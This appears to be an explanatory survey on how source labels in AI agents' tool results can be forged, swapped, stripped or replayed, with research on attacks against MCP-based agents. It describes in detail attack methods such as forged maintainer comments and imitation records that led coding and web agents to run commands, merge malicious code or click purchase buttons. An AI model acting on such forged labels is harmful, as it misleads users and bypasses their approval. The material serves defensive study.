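# Integrity of Source Labels on the Tool Results That AI Agents Act On

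## What a source label is and what depends on it

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that can carry out actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or releasing a payment. The model gets most of its information about the outside world through tools, which are programs that the software runs when the model calls them. Each tool returns a tool result, usually one or more structured records, such as an account balance with a currency and a date. Many records also include a source label, which identifies where their content came from. For example, the label may identify the bank ledger that held a balance, the sender of a message or the sensor that measured a temperature. It can also give the time of the information or its status, such as whether a figure is final or a forecast.

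Agents depend on source labels whenever their instructions treat some sources differently from others. A company may tell its agent to check payments only against the bank ledger, or to accept code fixes only from a project's maintainers. If a label is false, the agent can follow such an instruction exactly and still do the wrong thing, even when every figure it read was right.

### How a tool call works

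A language model produces text, so it cannot query a bank by itself. It can propose a call by writing the name of a tool and the arguments to give it. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the request to the tool and adds the answer to the text that the model reads next. The model may then propose another call. The action that matters in the end, such as a payment or an email, is usually a tool call too.

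The common standard for this exchange is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) recounts that before MCP, developers wrote separate connecting code for each vendor and had to change it whenever a model or tool changed. An MCP server offers tools, and a client, which is part of the runtime, calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that governs these calls, uses a weather service as its example. The client sends a message that names the tool `get_weather` and the location New York. The server returns a block of text that gives a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and the client passes the result to the model.

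That last step creates the difficulty. The runtime can match a response to the server it called, because it sent the request and the response repeats the request's ID number. But the model receives only text, with instructions, values and labels mixed together. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing long-running agents, traces the well-known problem of malicious instructions to the use of one natural-language channel for both instructions and data. Labels use the same channel, so the words "bank ledger" in a record look the same whoever wrote them.

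Even the runtime can trace a result only as far as the server that returned it. One treasury server may read from the bank's ledger, a forecasting spreadsheet and an old archive, and return figures from all of them over the same connection. Confirming that a figure came from the treasury server is not enough to determine which of these sources it came from.

### Value and label

The value is the content that the agent reasons with, such as a balance, a price or a reading. A label has integrity if it names the record's real source, whether or not the value is true. If a clerk has posted a ledger entry wrongly, the agent gets a false balance with an accurate label. The agent can also receive a well-founded forecast that is wrongly labeled as coming from the ledger.

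A source label specifies what a number measures, and without that the number is neither true nor false. For example, 4.2 million may be the right figure for a forecast and the wrong one for a ledger. A value "stays correct" under a false label if it still matches what its real source holds.

A claimed label, such as "source: bank ledger", rests only on text that the agent reads, however often the text repeats it. An authenticated label is one that software has checked against a key or channel that is outside the text and that an attacker does not control. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the reasons that agents attach to their actions. Its system treats those reasons as untrusted claims and compares them with facts that a server holds independently. If a fact is missing, the system does not accept the model's own assertion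 in its place. The same approach suits source labels.

### The treasury example

In an invented example, a company's treasury agent must decide whether to make a payment of 4.0 million. Its rule is to pay only if today's balance in the bank ledger covers the amount. A tool returns two records.

| Value | True source label | Label after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | Bank ledger, today | Cash forecast |
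| 4.2 million | Cash forecast | Bank ledger, today |

With the true labels, the agent compares the 3.1 million balance with the 4.0 million payment and holds the payment. After the swap, it sees 4.2 million labeled as coming from the ledger, concludes that the balance covers the payment, and pays. The account held only 3.1 million, so the company is 0.9 million short. The agent applied its rule and did its arithmetic correctly, and nobody altered a value.

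Checks on the values alone cannot detect the swap. Each record can be written as a pair (*v*, *s*), where *v* is the value and *s* is the label, with L for the ledger and F for the forecast. The records are (3.1, L) and (4.2, F) before the swap, and (3.1, F) and (4.2, L) after it. The list of values is (3.1, 4.2) both times, so any check that takes only the values as input must return the same answer. This holds for a range limit, software that looks for unusual figures, a control total (7.3 million before and after) and a comparison with a stored copy of the numbers. However, the payment rule uses the value labelled L, which has changed from 3.1 to 4.2.

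A fresh call to the bank would expose the swap. But that is a check on the label, because it retrieves what a known source holds. It also needs a route to the bank that the person who swapped the labels cannot interfere with.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' behaviour, distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from whatever influenced it, and points out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. In this case, the forecast caused the payment but did not support the claim that today's ledger balance was large enough.

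### Injected instructions and falsified values

Two better-known attacks can produce the same bad payment. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. *SPA* distinguishes direct injection, through the prompt that the user submits, from indirect injection, through an email, webpage, file or tool output that the agent reads later. A line in an invoice telling the treasury agent to skip the balance check would be indirect injection, and a filter that looks for commands could detect it. The swapped records contain no command. Some injection attacks don't need one either. In another case that *SPA* describes, the agent carries out the steps that the user intended but sends the transfer to a bank account that the attacker chose. That attack still relies on a value that the attacker supplies, whereas both values in the treasury example are genuine.

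The other attack falsifies the values themselves. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tampered with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with about 42 million entries describing a large body of software. In one scenario they added an entry for a function that cleans user input, although the code contained no such function. An agent asked about the risk of a database attack followed the invented links and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. In the main test, which used pointed questions and a moderately sophisticated forgery, all nine models accepted the false security claims in all 269 valid trials. Acceptance fell to between 3 and 55 percent with open-ended questions, so a good part of that result is due to how the questions were worded.

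Like the treasury agent, these agents reasoned soundly from what they received, but the falsehood was in a different place. In one scenario, the researchers changed the properties of an entry already in the graph, so that its content became false while its origin remained legitimate. This is nearly the reverse of the label swap. A reviewer can find the error by comparing that entry with the actual code, whereas comparing the 4.2 million with the forecasting system will show that the number is exactly right. Attacks on the label itself are no longer hypothetical either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes agent data injection, one form of which is forging origin information in tool results.

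### What the Model Context Protocol lets a result state about its origin

The Model Context Protocol project released the current revision of its specification on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

Under the July revision, a tool result can carry its content in two fields. The `content` field holds a list of texts, images, audio clips, and links to or copies of documents. The `structuredContent` field holds data in JSON, the usual text format for structured records, and the server's author decides what goes into it. A treasury server can therefore write `"source": "bank_ledger"` next to a balance, but the protocol attaches no meaning to that `source` field. A server may also publish a schema that formally describes the shape of its results. The results must then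 conform to the schema, and clients should check that they do. The schema can require `source` to be text, or even to be one of two permitted names, but both swapped records would still pass.

A few standard fields come closer to identifying a result's origin. The server gives each linked or embedded document an address, gives each link a name, and can add annotations for the document's intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified. Each result should also include `serverInfo`, the obvious candidate for a source label, which contains the server's name and version. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says that implementations should not rely on this entry for security decisions, because servers report the information about themselves and the protocol does not verify it. The documentation of the official Python library, Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, repeats the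 warning. Two servers may also use the same name.

Neither the page on tools nor the overview defines a cryptographic check on the content of a result, so under these rules a source label in an MCP result is a claimed label. The protocol's authorization framework, which the July revision tightened, governs who may call a server, and an authorized call can still return a record with the wrong label.

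*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) had already criticised the design in January, based on an earlier revision. It objected that servers could claim permissions without proof, that they could send prompts to the model without authenticating the prompts' origin, and that trust spread implicitly between servers connected to the same application. The July revision deprecates sampling, the feature that lets servers send prompts, but sampling will keep working for at least a year. The objection about trust matters more for source labels, because an agent often reads results from several servers in one session.

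The maintainers know the difficulty from a related debate. MCP lets servers attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it reaches outside systems. These hints describe the tool in general, not any particular result, and a client must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server. Model Context Protocol (2026) recalled in a March post that when the idea first came up for review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". In response, the post distinguishes hints, which are still useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which are useful only if they are true and therefore belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. The ledger label in the treasury example is a contract by that test.

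Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still leaves open whether results should carry annotations of this kind at all, and it lists a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft. A standard field would help by giving every client the same place to look for a label, but it would not show that the label was true. A company that runs both the server and the client can already put its own cryptographic data into the protocol's general metadata field, but off-the-shelf clients will not read metadata keys they do not know.

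### Older ideas about provenance

Database researchers studied the origin of data long before there were AI agents. *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes a system for governing the documents that agents read, cites work by Buneman and colleagues from 2001. One idea from that tradition is where-provenance, the exact place in a source database from which a query copied a value. For the treasury agent, this would be the row and column of the ledger that held 3.1 million. W3C PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, covers more than databases. It describes a history in terms of entities (a balance, a report), the activities that produced or used them, and the agents responsible, which may be people, organisations or software. Both provide precise terms for writing a good label, but a provenance statement is itself data, and a person with write access can falsify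 it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of traces protected against tampering.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

That protection has to come from cryptography, and proposals for it repeatedly use three standard tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a second input that matches it. A reader can therefore use a hash to check whether a record has changed, provided that the reader obtained the correct hash by a route the attacker cannot reach. Otherwise the attacker can alter the record and compute a new hash, since the calculation needs no secret. Two programs may also write the same fields of a structured record in a different order and get different hashes, so Zhu and Wang recommend a fixed way of writing the record out before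 hashing it.

A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key that the sender and the receiver share. The sender computes a short tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*, and the receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. Without the key, an attacker cannot make a valid tag for an altered message. But because both parties hold the same key, an auditor cannot tell from the tag which of them produced it.

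A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. An auditor can therefore attribute a signed message to the holder of the private key, as long as nobody has stolen that key and the public key belongs to the supposed signer.

A MAC or signature protects only the data its tag covers. If a treasury server uses one key to tag the numbers 3.1 million and 4.2 million without their labels, both tags remain valid if the labels trade places. A tag over the value and label together (a binding) fails if either changes. No tag makes a value true; for example, if a bank signs a ledger with a posting error, the signature on the wrong balance is still valid.

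## How a label can be changed while the value stays the same

The swap in the treasury example is one of five operations that can attach a false source label to a genuine value. The five differ mainly in the access an attacker needs.

| Operation | In the treasury example | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a label in free text | A comment on the forecast makes the model read 4.2 million as a ledger balance | One text field that the agent reads |
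| Replacing the source field | The forecast's source field changes to "bank ledger" | The server, its data or the connection |
| Swapping two labels | The ledger and forecast records trade labels | A step that handles both records |
| Removing a label | The forecast loses its label, and software fills in "bank ledger" | A step that can drop the field, plus a convenient default |
| Replaying an old record | Monday's ledger balance of 4.6 million arrives on Wednesday | A cache, queue or saved session |

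Suppose the company runs three checks on every record. A schema check requires the value field to contain a number and the source field, if there is one, to contain one of two permitted names. A range check rejects balances below zero or above 50 million. A hash check confirms that the hash of each value matches one that the original system stored. None of the three compares a value with its label.

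### Forging a label in free text

Many records include a field for free text, such as a comment or a payment reference. Someone who can comment on the forecast but not edit its figures can write a comment that imitates the layout of the surrounding records, so that the model mistakes 4.2 million for a ledger balance. Only the model's reading of the label changes. The value and the source field stay the same, and a program that read the source field would still find "cash forecast". The schema check accepts the comment because any text is valid in that field, and the other two checks get the same number as before.

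This can happen because programs and language models find the end of a field in different ways. Structured records use punctuation to mark where each field starts and stops. When a tool copies a user's comment into a record, it usually escapes any punctuation inside the comment, which means marking it as ordinary text. A parser, the program that decodes such records, follows fixed rules and treats everything up to the true closing mark as part of the comment. A language model relies on patterns in the text instead of fixed rules, so if part of a comment looks like the end of one record and the start of another, the model may treat it that way.

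*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, released in July 2026, measured how often this works. The researchers gave six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) emails, calendar entries, code discussions and similar data, and asked simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attacks on JSON records and 33.3 to 100 percent of attacks on summaries of web pages. Complete imitation records worked much better than loose fake fields, which succeeded in 11.8 to 20 percent of attacks on JSON. GPT-5.2 also accepted several kinds of false punctuation that a parser would reject, at similar rates, so the imitation did not have to be exact. All six models date from 2025, and their successors may do better or worse.

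The researchers also attacked commercial products:

- **Web agents.** Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser number the buttons on a page so that the model can refer to them. A planted product review described a harmless "Read More" button under the number of the real "Buy Now" button, and the agent clicked to buy. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.
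- **Coding agents.** Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI read a discussion on the code-hosting site GitHub, with instructions to apply only the maintainer's fix. A stranger's comment contained a forged maintainer's comment, and the agents ran the command in it.
- **Invented tool results.** The same three coding agents reviewed a proposed code change whose description imitated the record of an earlier tool call, complete with a harmless result. The agents concluded that they had already inspected the code, and merged the malicious version.

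In smaller demonstrations, ChatGPT and Claude attributed an email to the wrong sender, and Claude Code attributed a Slack message to the channel's administrator.

Most of these products ask for the user's approval before they act, but the prompts gave users little help in deciding. Claude in Chrome named the website where it would click, but not the button or the reason. Claude Code described its command as installing a package "as suggested by maintainer", which repeated the forged label to the user, the only person who could have questioned it. The prompt for the code change gave the proposal's number but nothing about what the agent had reviewed. The paper's conclusion that users would probably approve is an inference from this wording and was not tested with users.

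The researchers tested defences by adding 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
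| IsolateGPT | Separates planning from the handling of outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags | Adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | A model that cannot call tools reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from and applies policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls and their arguments by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between pieces of data | 0% |

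Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of attempts under any of these arrangements. Defences against injected commands do badly against label changes because the agent is still carrying out the user's task. Prompt Guard detected none of the 108 label-changing attacks, although it caught 326 of 935 injected commands. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 attacks and gave the right reason for one.

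The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed only 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent for the undefended agent. With random tags, the agent completed 83.3 percent. The tags mostly failed when the agent processed a whole list, such as when adding up transactions, because the agent included the forged entry even though it lacked the right tag. A treasury agent that totals balances across accounts does the same kind of work.

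An attacker must know the layout of the agent's data. This is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for cloud services, although the researchers worked it out for several of them. The Hacker News, a security news site, found no public report of the technique being used in real attacks. Woohyuk Choi, the paper's first author, told the site that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, and that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

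### Replacing the source field

An attacker can change the source field if they can write to the treasury server's data, or if they are on the network between server and client and the connection is poorly secured. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP's HTTP+SSE transport does not require clients to validate a server's certificate, which is the evidence of its identity. A client that skips this step may accept altered responses from an impostor. A properly secured connection prevents this, but the client will still receive any label that was changed on the server.

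The value, the field names and the number of records stay the same, and "bank ledger" is a permitted name, so all three checks pass. More elaborate formats have the same weakness. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a paper on governing tool-using agents, describes 160 test records built for its validator. All 160 had a valid structure, but the validator accepted only four. According to the paper, someone can fill in timing fields and conformance flags without running the process they describe.

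A dishonest server may be able to mislabel a genuine value without writing a false label. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), researchers built a tool that was supposed to return a named user's passkey. When the agent requested Emma's, the tool returned John's genuine passkey. The agent used it to look up the doors Emma could open, and the database query ran without error but returned John's doors. The agent's code was correct on inspection. The label "Emma" came from the agent's own request, so there was no source field to check.

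In the treasury example, an attacker who replaces one label risks detection. The agent then has two ledger balances, 3.1 and 4.2 million, and a rule requiring exactly one would expose the conflict.

### Swapping labels between two genuine records

A swap avoids that conflict because there is still one ledger record and one forecast. The attacker needs access to a step that handles both, such as the code that merges figures from the two systems. In a spreadsheet, sorting the column of values without the column of labels would be enough. All three checks pass, because both values and both labels are genuine and only the pairing is false. The hash check would fail only if it looked up the stored hash by source name, in which case it would also check the label, as a binding does.

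Genuine results can reach the wrong client without any attacker. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in the official MCP library for the TypeScript programming language. In versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, response data could leak from one client to another if several clients shared a server and transport instance. If two companies' treasury agents shared such a server, one could receive the other's real balance as the answer to its own request.

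### Removing a label so that a default applies

Software often fills in missing fields with default values. If nearly all records from the treasury server come from the ledger, a programmer may have the software treat any record without a source as a ledger record. An attacker who can delete the forecast's label can then pass it off as a ledger record, just as if they had forged the label, but without writing anything false. The value and all the other fields stay the same, so the range and hash checks pass. The schema check passes too, because the company made the source field optional. A schema that requires a source would reject the stripped record, provided the check runs before the software fills in the default.

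A missing label is weak evidence of tampering, because labels also disappear in normal processing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes this problem for photographs and video, where anyone can easily remove provenance data and some social media sites strip it during upload. Treating every unlabelled record as hostile would therefore block a lot of legitimate material, but trusting unlabelled records would let an attacker avoid suspicion by removing the label.

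*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes a case of the second kind in CaMeL. CaMeL's normal version labels untrusted data, and its policies restrict what the agent may do with data that carries the label. But when the isolated model extracted a value from a tool result, the software didn't copy the label to that value, so the policies treated it as trusted. The researchers considered this a programming error and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The error helps explain why adding policies lowered the attack success rate only from 25.0 to 23.1 percent.

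### Replaying a genuine but outdated record

Suppose the ledger held 4.6 million on Monday, and payments had reduced it to 3.1 million by Wednesday. An attacker who controls a cache answers Wednesday's call with Monday's record. If the label reads "bank ledger, today", it is now false, even though its text hasn't changed. The record still passes all three checks, and it would also pass a check of a hash of the entire record or of the bank's own signature. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for settling transactions between agents, calls replaying a validly signed item the subtlest way to make evidence look stronger than it is, because the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography. A full date in the label would make the replay detectable, but only if something compares it with the current date.

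In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested replays on eight models in three agent frameworks. In their main experiment, they took a genuine result from one task and delivered it in another. For example, an agent told to cancel order 2941 received the status of order 1837 and cancelled 1837. Averaged over seven kinds of task, 64.9 percent of trials ended with a wrong change to the simulated system. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.9 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 failed every banking trial and Claude Opus 5 failed none, with about ten trials for each framework.

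Outdated results about the right object were harder to reject. In a file-sharing scenario, most combinations of model and framework failed every time. Qwen3.8-Max accepted the outdated results, although it had rejected all the results from other tasks in the same scenario. A further test replayed results from another task to GPT-5.5. Adding fields for the result's age and version reduced errors from 100 to 60 percent for very old results but made no difference for moderately old ones. An explicit notice that the earlier authorization had been revoked reduced errors to 20 percent, while a silent change in the underlying system had no effect.

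### Content checks compared with source checks

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, compared a check on content alone with fixed rules on source and freshness. Their system, EvidenceNet, decides whether agents have finished reconfiguring a computer network. It collects readings from the routers and records which router produced each reading, in response to which command, and whether the network has changed since. The researchers supplied nine cases each of satisfactory readings from the wrong router, substituted records, and readings that a later fault had made outdated. The content check accepted all 27 cases, while the fixed rules rejected them all and accepted all nine sets of valid evidence.

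In another test by Zhang and colleagues, language models were not an adequate substitute for those rules. The researchers prepared 24 sets of evidence, each with one of four types of visible defect, such as an old snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24. A simple program rejected them all, but the researchers had written it for those four types, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it would catch defects that nobody anticipated.

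### When the source changes behind an unchanged label

The value can also change while the label stays the same. Suppose the treasury agent calls a tool named `get_ledger_balance`, and someone replaces the program behind that name with one that reads the forecast. The answers change, but the name, description and source field stay the same.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured the damage such a replacement can do. They ran an agent on 16 tasks that used four MCP servers, for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They then replaced each server with an altered version that had the same registry name and tool descriptions. To find the corrupted answers, they repeated the agent's calls on the original servers with the same arguments. Of the 1,476 calls they could check this way, 93 had returned a wrong answer, affecting 15 of the 16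 tasks. The benchmark's measure of task success stayed at 100 percent, so a company that monitored only whether its agent completed its tasks would not have noticed the errors.

ProbeID, the proposed remedy, tests what a tool does and ignores what it is called. When a company first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test inputs and stores the answers. Before later use it sends *m* of those inputs again and calculates the average difference

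D = (1/*m*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ),

where each *d* runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. It disregards details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if D exceeds a threshold.

With this check in place, 20 of 1,159 checkable calls returned wrong answers, and 9 of the 16 tasks were affected. ProbeID refused another 102 calls, but none when the servers were genuine. Two repetitions of the whole experiment gave the same numbers of affected tasks, although the numbers of calls varied slightly.

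All the remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never reached the altered behaviour. One calculated a property of a stored table of numbers, but the test inputs named tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error message. The other converted units in batches, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it. If an altered tool gives different answers on a fraction *p* of possible test inputs, the chance that *m* random tests all miss the change is (1 − *p*)^*m*. For *p* = 0.05 and *m* = 64 that is about 4 percent, but for these two tools *p* was effectively zero, so more tests would not have helped. An altered tool can also pass when the tests do detect a difference, if that difference is within the threshold. In a separate study, changes that affected one input in twenty passed the check on 14 of 22 tools.

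The main version of the check needs roughly 500 test calls for each decision. A simpler version, which counts any difference as a complete mismatch, used only 32 inputs per tool and left 22 wrong answers in 8 tasks. Both versions assume that the tool was honest when the company approved it and that an attacker has not learned the test inputs. A live ledger balance is also hard to check because it changes from day to day, so a stored answer soon goes out of date.

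Sources can also change without an attacker. Chen and colleagues sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 publicly available servers over eleven weeks, with the version numbers fixed. Seven tools changed their answers while their recorded version numbers stayed the same. Three of these reported the weather and were giving new information. Another three changed the wording of their error messages after the same version was reinstalled, apparently because a library they depended on had no fixed version. The seventh, which recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, gradually changed its answers until they no longer resembled the originals. The researchers found no sign of malice in these changes.

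## How agents respond to true and false labels

A false label does harm only if the agent acts on it. An agent that ignored labels would not be misled by forged ones, but it could not follow a rule such as making payments only on the basis of the bank ledger. In experiments from 2026, labels usually changed models' behaviour less than a careful user would want, but a single forged line sometimes changed it a lot.

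### Changing only the label

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, came closest to changing only the label. They assembled 450 tasks, writing 250 themselves and adapting the rest from public benchmarks. In each task, a model had to choose its next action, meaning a tool and the arguments to pass to it. Each prompt contained enough reliable evidence to identify one correct action, along with a policy on which sources could determine that action. The researchers then inserted another statement, marked `TRUSTED_CURRENT` in one version of the prompt and `UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL` in the other, with the same wording and position in both.

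In a shop task, for instance, the correct action was to exchange some items. The supporting statement was that the customer had requested an exchange, and the competing statement was an instruction to cancel the order instead. Across five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), changing the label changed the action in 5.4 percent of comparisons for competing statements and 1.7 percent for supporting statements.

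| Model | Errors with no added statement | Errors, competing statement marked trusted | Errors, competing statement marked untrusted | Actions that changed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
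| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

The agent did the same thing about 95 times in 100 whichever label the competing statement had. This is weak evidence that labels hardly matter, because the rest of the prompt already pointed to the right action. The agent therefore seldom followed even a contradiction from a trusted source. The treasury agent has only the labels to go on, so 5.4 percent is a poor estimate of how often a label swap would succeed there.

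Statements marked untrusted also influenced the agents. An agent that fully obeyed the policy would make no more errors after reading a competing statement marked untrusted, but the average error rate rose from 6.7 to 9.5 percent. Liao and colleagues found the same influence in cases where the action did not change. They scored the correct action by adding up log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) over its tokens (words or pieces of words), where *q* is the probability the model gave each token. A competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted, so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's effect.

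On balance the label helped. Changing it from trusted to untrusted turned 4.0 percent of choices from wrong to right and 1.2 percent from right to wrong. The written policy also helped, but it seems to have made the models more accurate in general without making them much better at telling sources apart. Removing the policy raised the error rate from 9.5 to 14.9 percent after an untrusted competing statement, and from 12.2 to 15.9 percent after a trusted one. The share of actions that changed with the label was nearly the same with and without the policy (5.1 and 5.4 percent).

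Untrusted text can also start to affect an agent's answer when better evidence is removed. In a baggage task, the current user authorized two bags, while an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B answered two. It answered four when the researchers deleted the user's authorization, and two again when they also deleted the old preference. This pattern, in which the agent errs only when the authorized evidence is missing and the unauthorized evidence remains, occurred in 2.4 percent of such comparisons.

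The label in these tests was a line of text in a prompt, not a real tool connection, and the models are small or fairly old. Liao and colleagues present the rates as stress-test results, not as estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

### Tool results and plain text

The position of text in a model's input can act as a label. Interfaces for calling a model mark tool results separately from ordinary conversation, so the model might treat any text in the tool-result position as something it has looked up. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5 with an artificial task. The model had to give the colour code of a named item by answering AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. Bronder planted a wrong code in one part of the conversation and counted how often the model repeated it.

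| Where the wrong code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | | |
| The model's own earlier statement | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | |
| A tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| A tool result with added notes, including "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | | |
| Plain text announced in advance | | | 60 of 60 |

In the third study, which used a fairer comparison, the model relied on the plain text at least as much as on the tool result. The opening message told the model to inspect two records, one arriving as a tool result and one as plain text, and both then appeared in the same final message. The first two studies had suggested that tool results have special authority. That earlier gap probably arose because the prompt had told the model to retrieve a record and the tool result was that record, whereas the prompt had not asked for the model's own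 earlier statement.

The model repeated the wrong code about as often with the "unchecked" note as without it. When the planted code was correct, the model gave it in 3 of 12 trials with the note and 11 of 12 without. Bronder had added ten fields at once and reordered the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a single author, one model and one synthetic task, and the raw data are not public. The rate for tool results also halved between two runs four days apart, for no known reason. Nothing indicated to the model that the planted code was wrong, so repeating it was a reasonable way to do the task.

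In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with six models and three kinds of false information. They delivered the same content as a tool result, as a user message, or under a heading that presented it as background context.

| False content | As a tool result | From the user | As background context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
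| Summaries written by another model | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Output of a calculation | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The percentages give the share of final answers that used the false content. The form of delivery made little difference for facts and summaries, so the results don't support a general claim that models trust tool results more than plain text. It mattered much more for arithmetic, where models almost never accepted a wrong sum from a user but accepted it from a code-running tool two times in five. The three conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call and in how the exchange ran, so the position of the text may not explain the whole gap.

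### Reliability labels on web results

Yang and colleagues also tested explicit labels. They rewrote real search results so that a plausible wrong answer fitted the text, for example that Olaf Scholz is Germany's current chancellor. Without labels, 14 models used the wrong answer in 68.0 percent of cases on average. A smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave roughly half. The researchers then labeled the false results and told six of the 14 models to take the labels into account.

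The six models used the false answer in 70.3 percent of cases when the tool result had a "Low" reliability label and in 74.9 percent when it had a "High" label. Every model used it less often under "Low", by between 0.9 points (GPT-5.4 mini) and 7.4 points (GPT-OSS-20B). "Low" was the accurate label, since the results were false, but the models still used most of the results that carried it. With no label, the rate was 75.4 percent, but this comparison is less clean because those prompts also lacked the instruction to consider labels.

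The names of sources mattered even less. Adoption was 72.4 percent for results labelled Wikipedia, 72.2 for Reuters, 72.0 for Reddit and 71.1 for X. Bronder cites research on latent source preferences, a model's unstated tendencies to favour some sources over others. If these six models had such preferences, they changed adoption by only about one percentage point here. A forger who relabelled a Reddit post as Reuters would have gained almost nothing in this test, because the models adopted results labelled Reddit nearly as often.

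Models can give users false content without a warning, even when their written reasoning identifies a problem with it. When two Qwen models used a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9 and 96.0 percent of cases and often included the correct number. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2 percent of the answers that used false content warned the user.

### Source markers inside the model

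Another way to test whether a model registers a source is to look at its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about the text from these numbers. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes on four open-weight models to tell whether a passage came from the system prompt, the user, a retrieved document or the agent's memory. The probes were right 97.5 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

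Leong's controls suggest that this result reflects superficial features of the text rather than an internal record of where the information came from. Each source had its own formatting marks, and when Leong removed them, accuracy fell to chance. The probes also did nearly as well at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text. In a related test, probes could tell even nonsense metadata apart almost perfectly.

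Leong then ran a stricter test on two of the models, with 2,160 passages for each. The passages presented the same instructions as coming from the user or from a retrieved document, with formatting and position held fixed or balanced between the two. Probes again separated the two sources well, scoring 95 to 100 percent. But they were just as good at separating "I am instructing you" from "I hereby order", two phrases that name the same source. A probe trained on sentences in one grammatical form also did no better than about chance on sentences in another. The probes had apparently learned particular phrases rather than a general idea of "from the user".

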